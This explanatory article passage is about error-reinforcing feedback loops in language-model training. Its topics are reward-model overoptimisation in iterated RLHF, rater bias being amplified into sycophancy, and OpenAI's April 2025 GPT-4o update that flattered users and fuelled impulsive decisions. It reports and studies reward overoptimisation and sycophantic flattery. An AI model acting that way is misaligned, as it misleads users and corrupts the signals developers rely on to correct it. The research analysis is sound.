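For the language model, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the answers to questions about percentages, ratios and fractions by 1.25. Accuracy on these questions fell from 67% to 11% after 1,000 steps and later to about 6%, while accuracy on other questions fell only from 77% to about 70%. Meanwhile, the training loss kept improving, which is usually a sign of successful learning.

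In a version with feedback, the model first trained on wrong answers for 200 steps. After that, its own answers helped decide whether it next trained on the right or the wrong answer to each question. Accuracy fell to 31% after the first 200 steps and to 13% by step 1,700. The model's own answers therefore helped sustain the error, but they did not make it worse than a fixed set of wrong answers did.

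### Reward models and human raters

Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no answer that a program can check. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model trains to get high scores from the reward model. In the usual formula, if two answers have scores R₁ and R₂, people prefer the first with probability

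1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

The reward model learns from answers that people have compared. As the language model changes, it can produce unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates. A common remedy is to have people compare the new answers and then retrain the reward model.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this process, with a large reward model in place of the human raters. Retraining brought the reward models closer to the large model's judgments, but the improvement slowed after three rounds and some overrating remained. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original version each time worked best. When training continued from the latest version, the model often could not recover from earlier mistakes. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds helped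 little unless those models were larger.

Retraining worked because the simulated rater was correct by definition. Real raters can share a bias, and retraining then makes the reward model reproduce it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how such a bias passes through the reward model into the language model's answers. The effect can be large even if the bias is small. If people choose an agreeable answer over an equally good critical one 55% of the time, then by the formula above, the agreeable answer's score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2.

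Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the model's starting point. With a penalty of strength k, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/k). At k = 0.1 that factor is 7.4, so a model that was agreeable half the time becomes agreeable 88% of the time.

If every round restarts from the original model, the model agrees 88% of the time after each round. That policy is performatively stable, but it still agrees too often. If each round starts from the previous round's model instead, the odds of agreeing multiply by 7.4 every round, so the model agrees 98% of the time after two rounds and 99.8% after three.

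In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in practice. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them to prefer answers from their latest version over answers from the original model. The traits often grew stronger when training continued from the latest version, but mostly did not when it restarted. The researchers assumed that users always prefer the newer answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often real feedback would have this effect.

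### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled their anger. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update was trained with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

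Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its general tests looked good, none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to go ahead because users in a small trial liked the model. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward, so it was a poor check on whether those ratings were biased. OpenAI describes a single update, which it withdrew within days, and doesn't report that ratings of the sycophantic version went into further training. The episode is therefore evidence of a biased reward, but not of errors compounding over several rounds.

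*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also traces the problem to people's preferences rather than to reward models failing to learn them. Its analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and either assumption could affect the predicted size of the effect.

### Training on generated text

As language models produce more of the text on the internet, later models will learn more from the output of earlier ones. Roe and colleagues tested whether this strengthens a model's traits. They trained models on documents written by their predecessors, and a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. In most runs it stayed the same or faded. When a trait did grow stronger, the text usually became less coherent.

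Repeated copying can also lose information. Suppose 1 in 100 human texts contains a rare word, and each new model reproduces the word frequencies of 100 texts by the previous model. The first model's 100 texts have a 37% chance of not containing the word, in which case no later model can use it. If every model also trains on the original 100 human texts, the word is never lost, because half of the training data is human and the word's share can't fall below 0.5%.

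### What each correction adds from outside

These loops persist when nothing in the model's rewards can contradict its mistakes. The main corrections differ in the new information they add.

| Correction | Outside information | Errors that can remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking answers | The correct answer to each question | Errors on questions nobody can check |
| Ensemble | Where other models disagree | Errors that all the models share |
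| Independent human feedback | People's opinions of the answers | Biases that the raters share |

Checking answers is the most direct correction, and checking only some of them can still help. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, correcting 10% of the over-rewards raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. A developer could get roughly the same effect by checking a random tenth of the questions.

An ensemble is useful only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three models each get 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong, their majority vote is wrong on 22% when their errors are independent and on 30% when they all make the same errors. In Tan and colleagues' main experiment, the copies came from the same original model, and during training their combined answer was only two to five percentage points more accurate than the average copy's. *Co-RL* uses a more diverse group of models,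 which might share fewer errors.

Feedback can be independent of the current policy without adding outside information. Wilson and colleagues tried using majority answers from a frozen copy of the original model as feedback. These were nearly as accurate as the current model's majority answers but much less useful for training. Human raters add outside information, but if they see only the answers the current policy produces, they can't correct its errors about answers it never gives.

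Zhang and colleagues tested this last problem with a program that searches for the best experiment to run. After 332 observations, it wrongly rated a well-explored region above a better one it had neglected. Ten accurate observations at random locations corrected none of 19 such errors, but five in the neglected region corrected all of them. The researchers knew which region to check because they had designed the problem.
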